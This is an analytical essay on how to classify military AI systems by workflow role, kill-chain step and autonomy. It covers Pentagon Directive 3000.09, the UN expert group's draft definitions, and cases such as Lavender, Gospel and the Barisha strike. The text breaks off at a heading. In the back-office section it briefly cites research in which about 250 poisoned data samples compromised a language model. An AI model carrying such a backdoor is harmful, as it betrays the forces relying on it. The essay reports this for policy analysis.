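# Classifying military AI systems by workflow role and decision authority

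## What a classification of military AI is and who uses it

A classification of military artificial intelligence (AI) sorts systems by type so that the people who buy, test, use or regulate them know which requirements apply. Armed forces have not agreed on a classification, and they have many systems to classify. The Pentagon alone is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog.

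The term "military AI" covers very different systems. The US Air Force's PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant) helps maintenance crews forecast what will need repair. Image classifiers pick out vehicles in satellite pictures. Lavender, an Israeli database, scores people by their phone and social-media patterns and flags the highest scorers as possible targets. The American anti-ship missile LRASM can select its own target from a group of vessels.

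Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, examined systems like these and found that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. A maintenance forecaster such as PANDA may learn too little about catastrophic failures, because crashes often destroy the aircraft's data. That defect is unrelated to the main objection to Lavender, which is that officers may hand over the judgement of who might be killed. The objection to Lavender applies poorly to a missile, since nobody reads the missile's output before it strikes. The worry with a missile is whether it recognises the right ship. Rules have the same problem, since a requirement that an operator be able to abort an attack would mean nothing for PANDA.

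Wood and colleagues conclude that writers should mostly drop the word "AI" and name the system they mean, except at the highest level of law, where some umbrella term has to set the scope. This seems right for an argument about one system. But an armed force with 300 systems can't write a separate set of rules for each, so it has to group them and decide which properties to group them by.

### Five kinds of scheme

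People use "taxonomy" loosely for at least five different objects.

A glossary defines terms but doesn't classify systems on its own. In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) want the Pentagon to adopt a glossary for uncrewed vehicles. They define an automatic system as one that runs a pre-programmed response to a trigger, as a proximity fuse does; a remote system as one that a person controls from a distance; and an autonomous system as one that interprets its surroundings and selects an action itself. They point out that a remotely piloted aircraft may navigate automatically in transit, so two of the terms can apply to one aircraft, and they recommend describing such machines subsystem by subsystem.

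A single-hierarchy taxonomy gives every system one place in a tree. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, groups applications under command and control, information and intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics and support, training and simulation, and a remainder for other organisational uses. Anyone can read such a list. But a supply truck that drives itself belongs under both logistics and autonomy, and a tree has room for it only once. (UNIDIR uses these as headings for a survey, where the overlap does little harm. As filing rules they would cause arguments.)

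A faceted record describes a system by several independent properties, called facets, instead of assigning it to a single category. Wood and colleagues offer policy writers a fill-in sentence that works this way, with four blanks: the system's core design or training, its family of capability, the step of work it serves, and the control arrangements around it. For Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, the entries might be: machine learning over drone footage and intercepted communications; locating and evaluating sites; target nomination; and human approval before any strike, by Israel's account. If the approval rule changed, only the last entry would need rewriting. The drawback is that four facets with five values each allow 625 combinations, and nobody will have written a rule for most of them.

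An ordinal scale ranks systems along one property without measuring the distance between ranks. Wood and colleagues distinguish advisory, recommendatory and executory systems, which can serve as a three-step scale. The step from recommending to executing may be far larger than the step from advising to recommending, so averaging the scores of a system's parts makes no sense.

An inventory lists what an organisation has. A register of the Pentagon's 300-odd projects, for example, would show an auditor what exists, but without classes it would not show how to treat any of them.

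Some computer scientists want to define military terms in an ontology, a formal, machine-readable statement of classes, their properties and the relations between them. Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025) argue for this approach in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*. Their model is a standard from the engineering body IEEE in which every robot is an agent, an agent applies a plan, and the plan must satisfy norms. An ontology like this helps software and standards committees keep their terms consistent, but somebody still has to decide which class a real drone belongs to.

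A workable shared classification would probably combine these forms in an inventory that describes each entry by several facets, rates one or two of those facets on ordinal scales, and defines its terms in a glossary.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Most debate about military AI focuses on two categories, autonomous weapon systems and decision support systems. A decision support system is software that gathers, analyses or recommends while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) says such a system can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, but need not do all three. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that merges sensor feeds into one picture for commanders. It recommends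 nothing, but the picture still influences what they decide.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People still make general decisions beforehand, such as what type of target to attack, and the weapon then selects the specific target. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. This is a working definition, because no definition is generally accepted in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

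An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. It is unclear how much protection that person provides. Pressure to decide quickly weakens it, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that at worst the operator becomes a passive approver and the decision support system effectively functions as an autonomous weapon.

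Hardware doesn't determine a system's category either, because the same system can change category when it switches modes. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American missile system with a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does.

Three phrases describe a person's role in an engagement. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot engage a target until a person has chosen or approved it. With a human "on the loop", the system can complete the engagement alone while a person supervises and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves or supervises the engagement once the system is running. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's class of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised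 class. "Out of the loop" is closest to the Pentagon's description of a fully autonomous weapon.

Officials don't keep to these meanings. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. But the classes just mentioned are based on that directive, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and include weapons that engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The statement makes sense only if "in the loop" means that some human is responsible somewhere, which is a much weaker claim.

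Even in their strict sense, the loop terms describe a person's position but not how much time or information the person has. A system is also not troubling just because it is autonomous. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) contrasts autonomous path planning, which hardly anyone objects to, with facial recognition for finding human targets, which many people object to.

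### Who needs what

Buyers need to classify a system early, while they are still writing requirements and comparing bids. Annett and colleagues want acquisition documents to specify how far a proposed system is automatic, remote or autonomous. Much of that information has to come from the seller, and Just Security warns that contractors will often describe products in whatever terms win the contract. So buyers need classes they can confirm from a demonstration or a technical document.

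Testers work with a much smaller unit, because a label like "decision support system" is far too coarse for their job. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services need only one safety review for a given system in a given configuration and use, until a significant change brings a risk that the first review did not cover. To apply that rule, a tester has to know exactly which version ran in which set-up. New Pentagon rules for software written with AI also require development teams to keep a record of models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

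A class matters to lawyers when a legal duty depends on it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Autonomous weapons clearly fall under it. Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear whether decision support systems do, though the International Committee of the Red Cross argues for reviewing those that form part of a weapon platform or influence how forces use weapons. Lawyers also want new terms to be consistent with existing law. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), from the Hague research institute HCSS, objects to AI vocabulary that uses "commander" and "command responsibility" differently from international criminal law.

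Commanders want to know what a system will do when the enemy jams its radio. A drone labeled "autonomous" that depends on a remote pilot will fail when its unit is counting on it, and Annett and colleagues treat this as much as a planning risk as a matter of language. Hepworth and colleagues use military doctrine to distinguish command, which covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, from the narrower task of control, which is directing execution. They expect people to move from controlling capable machines to commanding them by setting intent and limits. If so, a classification that recorded only the operator's controls would miss what the commander has delegated.

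Diplomats need wording that other governments will accept. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a text (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In November 2026, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The conference agreed to give experts two years to develop an instrument whose legal nature is still undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

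These users' needs conflict over how precise the terms should be. Prestes and colleagues want precise terms in regulation because loose ones let systems escape it. A law that defines AI as software that learns from users' data, for example, misses every system that doesn't learn. Prestes and colleagues also acknowledge that drafters sometimes choose vague terms so that a text can cover future cases. According to Just Security, in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. A tester can't test a system against that phrase, but it may be the only wording available to a diplomat.

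Timing also causes conflict, because the buyer classifies a system when it signs the contract, but what matters to the commander depends on later orders and settings. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which is "in the loop". Both descriptions can be accurate if the first refers to what the drone can do and the second to how forces use it.

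The counter-drone memorandum also calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A reviewer on that schedule will want a few broad classes, while a tester will want many narrow ones. A faceted record eases this conflict by letting each profession read its own fields, but people then have to fill in fields that only others will use.

### Four tests

Any proposed scheme has to answer four questions, and they pull against each other enough that passing one can mean failing another.

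Gaps in a classification tend to appear where technology has changed since it was written. Scale AI, an American software company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and execute multi-step actions. According to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall among the Pentagon's classes. Adding an "other" class formally covers every case, so a check for gaps should also consider how many systems fall into that class.

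Inter-rater agreement measures how often people who classify the same case separately choose the same class. Raw percentages can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If two officers each label nine systems in ten "decision support" at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Known disputes suggest that agreement on hard cases is poor. After a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, some analysts judged the Turkish Kargu-2 drone fully autonomous there, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. Experts also disagree about targeting software. Blanchard and Bruun treat it as decision support, while *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

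One test of a classification is whether a class changes what anyone must do. The class of weapons passes because Article 36 requires a legal review of them. A class that pointed only to the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI would create only a weak obligation. The tenets are guidance, not a classification, and the director of the watchdog's review told reporters that they rest on a memo, not a department instruction. KJZZ reports that of the 10 project officials the watchdog surveyed, four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

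A software update, a new mode or a change in the rules of engagement can put a system in a different class. The classification scheme also needs updating. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, CSIS notes. Annual review suits the technology better, but each revision could change what the classes in older records mean.

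Four views of what to classify by are in play:

- Sort systems by workflow role, meaning the step of military work at which the output enters and what people use it for.
- Sort them by whether the weapon can select and engage targets on its own.
- Grade them by how much decision authority, the recognised power to settle a question and the responsibility that goes with it, people have delegated to the system.
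- Record organisational effects, the changes a system causes in staffing, pace, skills, review and responsibility.

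## Sorting systems by their place in military work

A system's technical design is a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes will do. Wood and colleagues note that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same errors, and that the second is more worrying only because of what people do with its output. If an image classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in a training simulator, the error spoils an exercise. In an intelligence summary, the same error adds a launcher to an estimate that an analyst may later correct. On a list of proposed targets, it could get everyone on the bus killed. A classification by type of technology would put all three uses in one class, because the software is the same.

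*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for UNIDIR, lists AI capabilities for 18 military tasks, and the same capabilities often appear under different tasks. For example, identifying people and objects from sensor data appears under target analysis, assessing the strength of friendly and enemy forces, and surveying the environment for bombs and snipers. A buyer who knows only that a system recognises objects therefore knows very little about the job it will do.

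The step at which people use an output also determines what a tester should look for. For automated aerial refuelling, Wood and colleagues think the main question is whether the system can do the job. Their secondary concern is nearby civilian aircraft, which operating limits might address. For a tool that searches military regulations, the dangerous fault is a small change of wording, since a legal term and its everyday synonym can have different consequences in court. For a system that nominates targets, testing the software alone isn't enough, because how a screen presents a recommendation can incline people to accept it. Safeguards depend on the step too. For example, requiring the search tool to always display the original regulation would catch many wording errors.

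Staff also know many of the steps already. In the Mitchell Institute's *Scale Scope Speed Survivability* (2023), the steps of an attack let planners build forces and give them tasks. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence defines the same steps for the public in *What is the kill chain*, to explain why the country invests so heavily in AI for collecting and processing data and not just in weapons. The Indian defence think tank CENJOWS (2026) has used them to sort Israel's AI tools. Officers who disagree about whether a program is autonomous can probably still agree on who receives its output.

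### Steps of a decision and steps of an attack

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. A fighter takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and does it, then starts again by observing the result. Wood and colleagues place decision support systems in the first three steps. These systems sift raw intelligence and build a picture from it, then generate and rank possible courses of action.

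Air defence shows how AI could be used at each step. At the observe step, software can direct sensors towards a movement or a sound, which Grand-Clément lists as an existing capability. An article on a U.S. Air Force website describes how AI might handle the other three steps. To orient the commander, it would assemble a near-real-time picture of the air and predict the enemy's movements. At the decide step, it would give the commander a ranked list of approaching targets, with the best type of attack and the timing for each. Once the commander approved the list, AI would assign a weapon to each target and send the targeting data automatically. In this design, the commander has a formal role only at the decide step.

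The find-fix-track-target-engage-assess sequence covers only attacks. It is a widely used version of the targeting cycle, and soldiers often call it the kill chain. The definitions below follow the Ukraine's Ministry of Defence page, and most of the AI functions come from Grand-Clément:

- Find: identify an enemy object through surveillance. Image recognition can pick out a vehicle in drone footage.
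- Fix: establish the object's exact coordinates and confirm its status. Software can work out where a photograph was taken.
- Track: follow the object's movement in real time. Software can combine image recognition with other surveillance data to keep locating a vehicle as it moves.
- Target: choose the means of attack. A program can offer a menu of weapons suited to the target and its surroundings.
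- Engage: use the weapon. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module that it says can hit a target precisely even after the drone loses contact with its operator.
- Assess: check the result. Experts in 2023 expected software to estimate the damage from several kinds of weapon used at once.

The two sequences are compatible. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, treats the six steps of an attack as functions within the OODA loop and evaluates AI for each step. The loop also applies to work outside an attack, such as refuelling, where an operator still observes and decides. The six steps identify more specifically what an output is for.

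In the Ukrainian definitions, "target" means choosing a weapon, so Lavender, which picks out people, would fall under "find", though many readers would file it under "target". *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated explainer from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, avoids this confusion by using its own six stages instead of any state's official ones, running from sensor data through surveillance, identification and selection to the strike and its assessment. A form that offered officers only the six official words would probably get inconsistent answers about the most disputed systems, so it would need to print the definitions beside the words.

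### Work outside the sequences

Much of the daily work of armed forces isn't part of an attack and fits the OODA loop only loosely. Planners use software to simulate where forces should go, prepare for lost equipment or communications, and search for new tactics. Gamebreaker, a program that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2020, used AI to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial war games, in the hope of discovering strategies that commanders might overlook.

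In logistics, image recognition can spot cracks in propeller blades, and other software predicts when a unit will run short of supplies. Training systems supply computer opponents matched to the trainee's level. Administrative tools include GAMECHANGER, which helps Pentagon staff search policy documents and find conflicts between them, and Ask Sage, which helps with coding, acquisition and compliance. The German armed forces use iFinder, a search tool with a chatbot. Its maker claims that the chatbot can't hallucinate because it works from validated data. Wood and colleagues consider this claim almost certainly false.

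A classification by workflow role therefore needs a list of work that is much longer than either sequence.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Wood and colleagues use four groups: decision support, autonomous targeting, process optimisation and military bureaucracy. They call this a loose list and say it follows no general principle of classification. That is fair, because the groups are based on different properties. "Decision support" describes what an output does for a person, "autonomous" describes how a weapon operates, and "bureaucracy" names an area of work.

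Grand-Clément's study is closer to a pure classification by workflow role. It divides 18 tasks into four areas: command and control (eight tasks), information management (seven), logistics (two) and training (one). All of them are "upstream", meaning that they come before anyone selects or engages a target. The study leaves out the engage and assess steps, although estimates of battle damage reappear under assessing the impact of a campaign. It also leaves out medical care and the daily running of the armed forces, such as payroll. Grand-Clément drew up the tasks from earlier studies and interviews, and they don't follow any one country's doctrine. The list is therefore easier to share between countries, but staff would not already know all of it.

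Grand-Clément then described the AI itself with a second list of categories, which included perception, reasoning and planning. Software that judges whether vehicles can cross a piece of terrain, for example, counts as both perception and reasoning. One person assigned these categories twice and compared the results. This tests whether that person is consistent, but not whether different people would assign the same categories.

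The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) proposes a starting point for a defence taxonomy that separates technical, operational and military aspects. The main military aspect is criticality, which is based on the probability and severity of a feared event. The paper also divides activity into strategic, operational and tactical levels. These terms are familiar to soldiers, but the paper's description of the operational level mentions launching new products, which is closer to business than military usage. The agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) assigns a level to each of nine examples, treating tactical cases as short-term and strategic ones as long-term.

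The table shows where each scheme would put six kinds of system. If a scheme doesn't name the system, the table gives the nearest heading.

| System | Wood and colleagues | Grand-Clément | European Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that nominates targets | Decision support | Command and control | Tactical |
| Maintenance forecasting | Process optimisation | Logistics | No use case |
| Automated aerial refuelling | Process optimisation | Logistics | Tactical |
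| AI for wargames | Process optimisation | Training, or command and control | Operational |
| Search of policy documents | Bureaucracy | Left out | No use case |
| Drone that selects and engages targets | Autonomous targeting | Left out | Tactical |

Some of these differences are only in the labels. "Process optimisation" and "logistics" cover much of the same work and could easily be mapped to each other. The European levels classify systems on a different basis. Refuelling and an armed autonomous drone are both tactical because both involve people acting over a short time, so the level helps to identify who is involved but gives almost no indication of what could go wrong. The level would be a reasonable extra facet alongside workflow role.

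Wargaming is harder to place, because the same simulation can be used to teach officers or test a real plan. Wood and colleagues discuss it as a way of developing tactics, while the European agency's nearest example is mission training. Errors in a game may teach officers bad habits if it is used for training, but may go straight into an operation if it is used for planning. A record should therefore include the buyer's intended use.

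The boundary that Grand-Clément draws at target selection is a more serious problem. It puts identifying the most relevant targets upstream and selecting a target downstream. Gospel, the Israeli system that proposes buildings to strike, belongs upstream if officers choose among its proposals. If they approve nearly all of them, Gospel is in practice selecting the targets, which is downstream work.

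### Starting an operation, choosing targets, using weapons

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, draw this boundary differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They divide military operations into three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a target. Decision support systems that recommend targets belong to the second stage, and they say these are not weapon systems. People decide whether to proceed and, if so, pass the targets to operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous.

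This division is useful for drafting rules. A limit on autonomous weapons would apply to the third stage but not to targeting software, so a legislature worried about that software would need a separate rule. The division also puts Horowitz and Kahn at odds with CSIS over whether targeting software can itself be a weapon system. But the three stages are too coarse to be a full list of workflow roles. The second covers everything from finding a vehicle to choosing a bomb, and logistics and administration have no stage of their own.

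An AI system can be very dangerous without being a weapon system, and Horowitz seems to agree. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider introduced an interview with Horowitz by saying that the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

### When "only intelligence" isn't low stakes

One objection to sorting by workflow role is that an early step can shape a later decision. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) makes the general argument that decisions are the outputs of a process, not single moments. If a cook uses chilli powder in place of nutmeg, the dinner changes, even though the diner still decides whether to eat it. Similarly, software that filters reports or ranks options affects what a commander orders. People debating who controls the final choice can miss that a good deal of control may have been given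 up before then.

Before an operation, US Army and Marine Corps staff identify "decision points", the moments at which they expect the commander to have to choose. They list possible responses in a kind of spreadsheet called a decision support matrix, so that the relevant response is ready if events meet certain criteria. During the operation, somebody has to judge whether events have met the criteria, using reports that arrive quickly and may contain enemy deception. An AI system given that job would do much to determine which prepared response the commander chooses, even though it would not recommend a response or fire a weapon.

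Something like this may have happened in 2019 in Barisha, a Syrian village, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In *Maven's dawn*, which draws partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports that image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Two men in the vehicle died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

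On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which a test of detection accuracy would have counted as a success. The harm came from what people concluded about the vehicle and how quickly they acted. This is one case, and the commander may have had other reasons to strike. But if nobody else had noticed the vehicle, the attack seems unlikely to have happened without the software's detection.

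The label on an output can also change as the output moves between steps. In a fictional story by Airwars, based on technology already in use, algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity. The sites then become "potential targets", although the algorithms detected only changes in the images.

In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) worries that someone could approve, within seconds, a targeting recommendation that draws on a partly hallucinated intelligence assessment. That seems plausible, but Hehir's main example, the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, is weak evidence about AI because, as Hehir acknowledges, most of the blame has fallen on human error. The attack, which killed nearly 200 children and teachers, does show how much damage bad intelligence can do when people act on it quickly.

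AI systems used for back-office work can also pose risks. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 pieces of poisoned data compromised a language model, and they consider such models highly risky even for mundane military tasks. Grand-Clément also questions "low risk" labels, because handing data classification or summarisation to AI could affect whether and how forces use weapons. She suspects that AI will enter upstream tasks more easily because it is less visible there. If so, classifying early steps as safe would reduce scrutiny of the tasks where AI is easiest to adopt.

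All this is a good argument against using the steps as a scale of danger, but a much weaker one against recording them. In Barisha, the important facts about the detection were who received it and what they used it for. A workflow role should include both, so an entry that reads only "intelligence" is too short.

### When one platform covers several steps

The other objection is that a system may span several steps. One of the European Defence Agency's use cases is a network of radars, cameras and audio sensors that watches a country's airspace. The network would detect, classify and track hostile aircraft and instruct weapon stations to neutralise hostile drones. Its functions therefore run from "find" to "engage", and sorting it by the use case's title alone would put it in the wrong place. The agency describes its purpose as situational awareness and classifies it as a decision support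 system.

Autonomous aircraft have the same problem. Wood and colleagues list the jobs AI might do in a drone that accompanies human pilots, from navigation and saving fuel to selecting targets, releasing weapons and assessing the damage. Data platforms such as Palantir's MetaConstellation and the larger Maven Smart System also combine many functions.

This difficulty also arises without AI. The Mitchell Institute wants the US Air Force to buy more F-35s and B-21s because each can complete a kill chain on its own when communications fail. For the longer term, it also recommends spreading the steps across many separate systems, which air battle managers would combine in real time. A classification has to cover both a single machine that performs every step and an attack whose steps are divided among a dozen machines.

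The best reply is to have the record list every step at which people or machines use a system's output, instead of a single step, and where each output goes next. The record for the European sensor network would have separate lines for detections, classifications, tracks and instructions to weapon stations. Each line would show which person or machine receives the output and what they do with it. The use case doesn't specify whether an operator must confirm an instruction before a weapon fires, and a buyer completing the fourth line would need to find out. For Barisha, the record would have shown that vehicle detections could go to a ground commander able to order a strike.

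A record like this describes a use, so the same product may need different entries in different units. Wood and colleagues think that whether a use is acceptable usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself. If battle managers choose the next system in the chain during an operation, the buyer can list the permitted recipients but can't know which of them will get a particular output.

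Officials also have to stop tracing an output's effects somewhere. A maintenance forecast affects which aircraft can fly, and therefore which weapons are available. If officials follow such links far enough, nearly every output leads to a strike. One workable rule would be to follow an output until it reaches a person who checks it against independent evidence. Under this rule, officials would stop tracing a maintenance forecast at the mechanic who opens the engine to confirm it, but they would trace a detection all the way to the strike if a commander acts on it directly. The rule works only if the person actually does the check, which may not happen in a hurried operation.

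## Sorting systems by whether the weapon is autonomous

Once a crew launches a weapon that chooses its own targets, there may be no one left to check its choice before it strikes. This is the main reason to sort military AI systems first by whether they are autonomous weapons. Killing people also has graver legal consequences than anything else armed forces do, so if lawmakers can agree on only one clear line, there is a good case for drawing it between these weapons and all other systems.

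The law of targeting strengthens this case. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The international lawyer Aurel Sari divides this duty into four tasks in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026): gathering information about the target, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that this object is the one the weapon will hit. If a person picks the target, people can finish all four tasks before launch. If the weapon picks it, the weapon has to do the last task itself while in use. Commanders can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they can't know whether the object a sensor later finds will be a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

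The line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons marks a difference in who can carry out a legal duty. The boundary between logistics and administration, for example, has no comparable legal basis.

### The Pentagon's classes

Directive 3000.09 from the US Department of Defense has three classes:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
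- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to" engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track them, rank them, time the shot and home in.

Weapons in all three classes, including semi-autonomous ones, must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains this broadly, as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The standard does not require somebody to approve each shot.

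The class helps determine who must approve a weapon. By default, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, bases or deployed uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects, and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

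These classes have practical consequences, which many proposed schemes lack. But outsiders can't easily tell how consistently officials apply them. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has revealed little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the directive to be updated by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording still seems to be in force.

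Noah Tan, writing for Just Security in July 2026, argued that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. On this view, much of the trouble comes from treating different terms as synonyms. The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic supports this. According to Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, it was partly about the difference between the company's phrase, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term includes crew-supervised guns, so two sides could disagree about a ban even if they agreed about every particular weapon.

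An update could usefully settle whether the class depends on what a weapon can do or on how people use it. The definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what it can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous one is based on what it is intended to do, so some missiles fit both. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement, gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. US practice treats the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself. But the exemption from senior review depends on whether the weapon has an autonomous mode at all, so a buyer could accurately call this missile semi-autonomous in its planned use and still have to send it for senior review.

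### The UN group's wording

The closest thing to an international definition is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

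Delegates had argued for two years about whether "identify" belonged in the definition. The chair's text omitted the word in May 2025 and included it again in December. A list joined by "and" could require a machine to identify targets, choose among them and attack, so a system might escape the definition if people identified the possible targets and the machine did the rest. One delegate in a United Nations transcript wanted wording that would keep such systems in. Otherwise, a government might avoid the rules by giving an operator a token part in identification.

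Sari would drop "identify", keep "select and engage" and read "select" as including identification, because neither identifying nor selecting is a single act. Before launch, people choose a category of target, build a profile of it and decide how close a match must be. After launch, the weapon compares what it senses with that profile. Both jobs are split between people and machine, so it makes more sense to ask who chooses the specific object. If a person has already identified that exact object, the weapon is in effect attacking a target that the person chose. Sari's wording seems cleaner, but "identify" was still in the June 2026 draft, and the chair was still using all three verbs on 4 September.

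A related dispute was over how much a person can decide in advance before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. Under the December draft, a weapon still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. Without that rule the category would be nearly empty, since someone nearly always sets those parameters. Paragraph 25 of the later text added an exclusion for weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen.

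Several states thought this exclusion was too broad. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session, Ireland's delegate called it a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Bangladesh's delegate preferred "a group of specific targets", fearing that a "specific group" could be a broad category from which the machine picks individuals. South Korea's delegate sided with the chair and thought the change unnecessary.

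Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, interpreted a "specific group" as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, according to a United Nations transcript. If the system decides which members of a class to attack, it still counts as autonomous. The chair also said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. This answers much of Bangladesh's objection but little of Ireland's. Much also depends on an oral statement, which a government that wanted a looser reading might contest.

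The wording on human control also changed late. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a speech on 1 September, published in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns, which suggests that a change was already under discussion. By 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was referring to "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same order when presenting the report the following week. In this order, "human" clearly applies only to judgement, so a government could argue that software may supply the control. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its reading, the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control.

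The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. But Russia, China and the United Kingdom all welcomed the report, and a stricter text would probably not have won the support of all three.

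The two-year mandate that the review conference gave the experts in November was also a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled for "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A News reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Paragraph 25 therefore remains a working characterisation, and its text allows for later changes. An armed force can use it in its records, but it creates no duties by itself.

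### Three weapons

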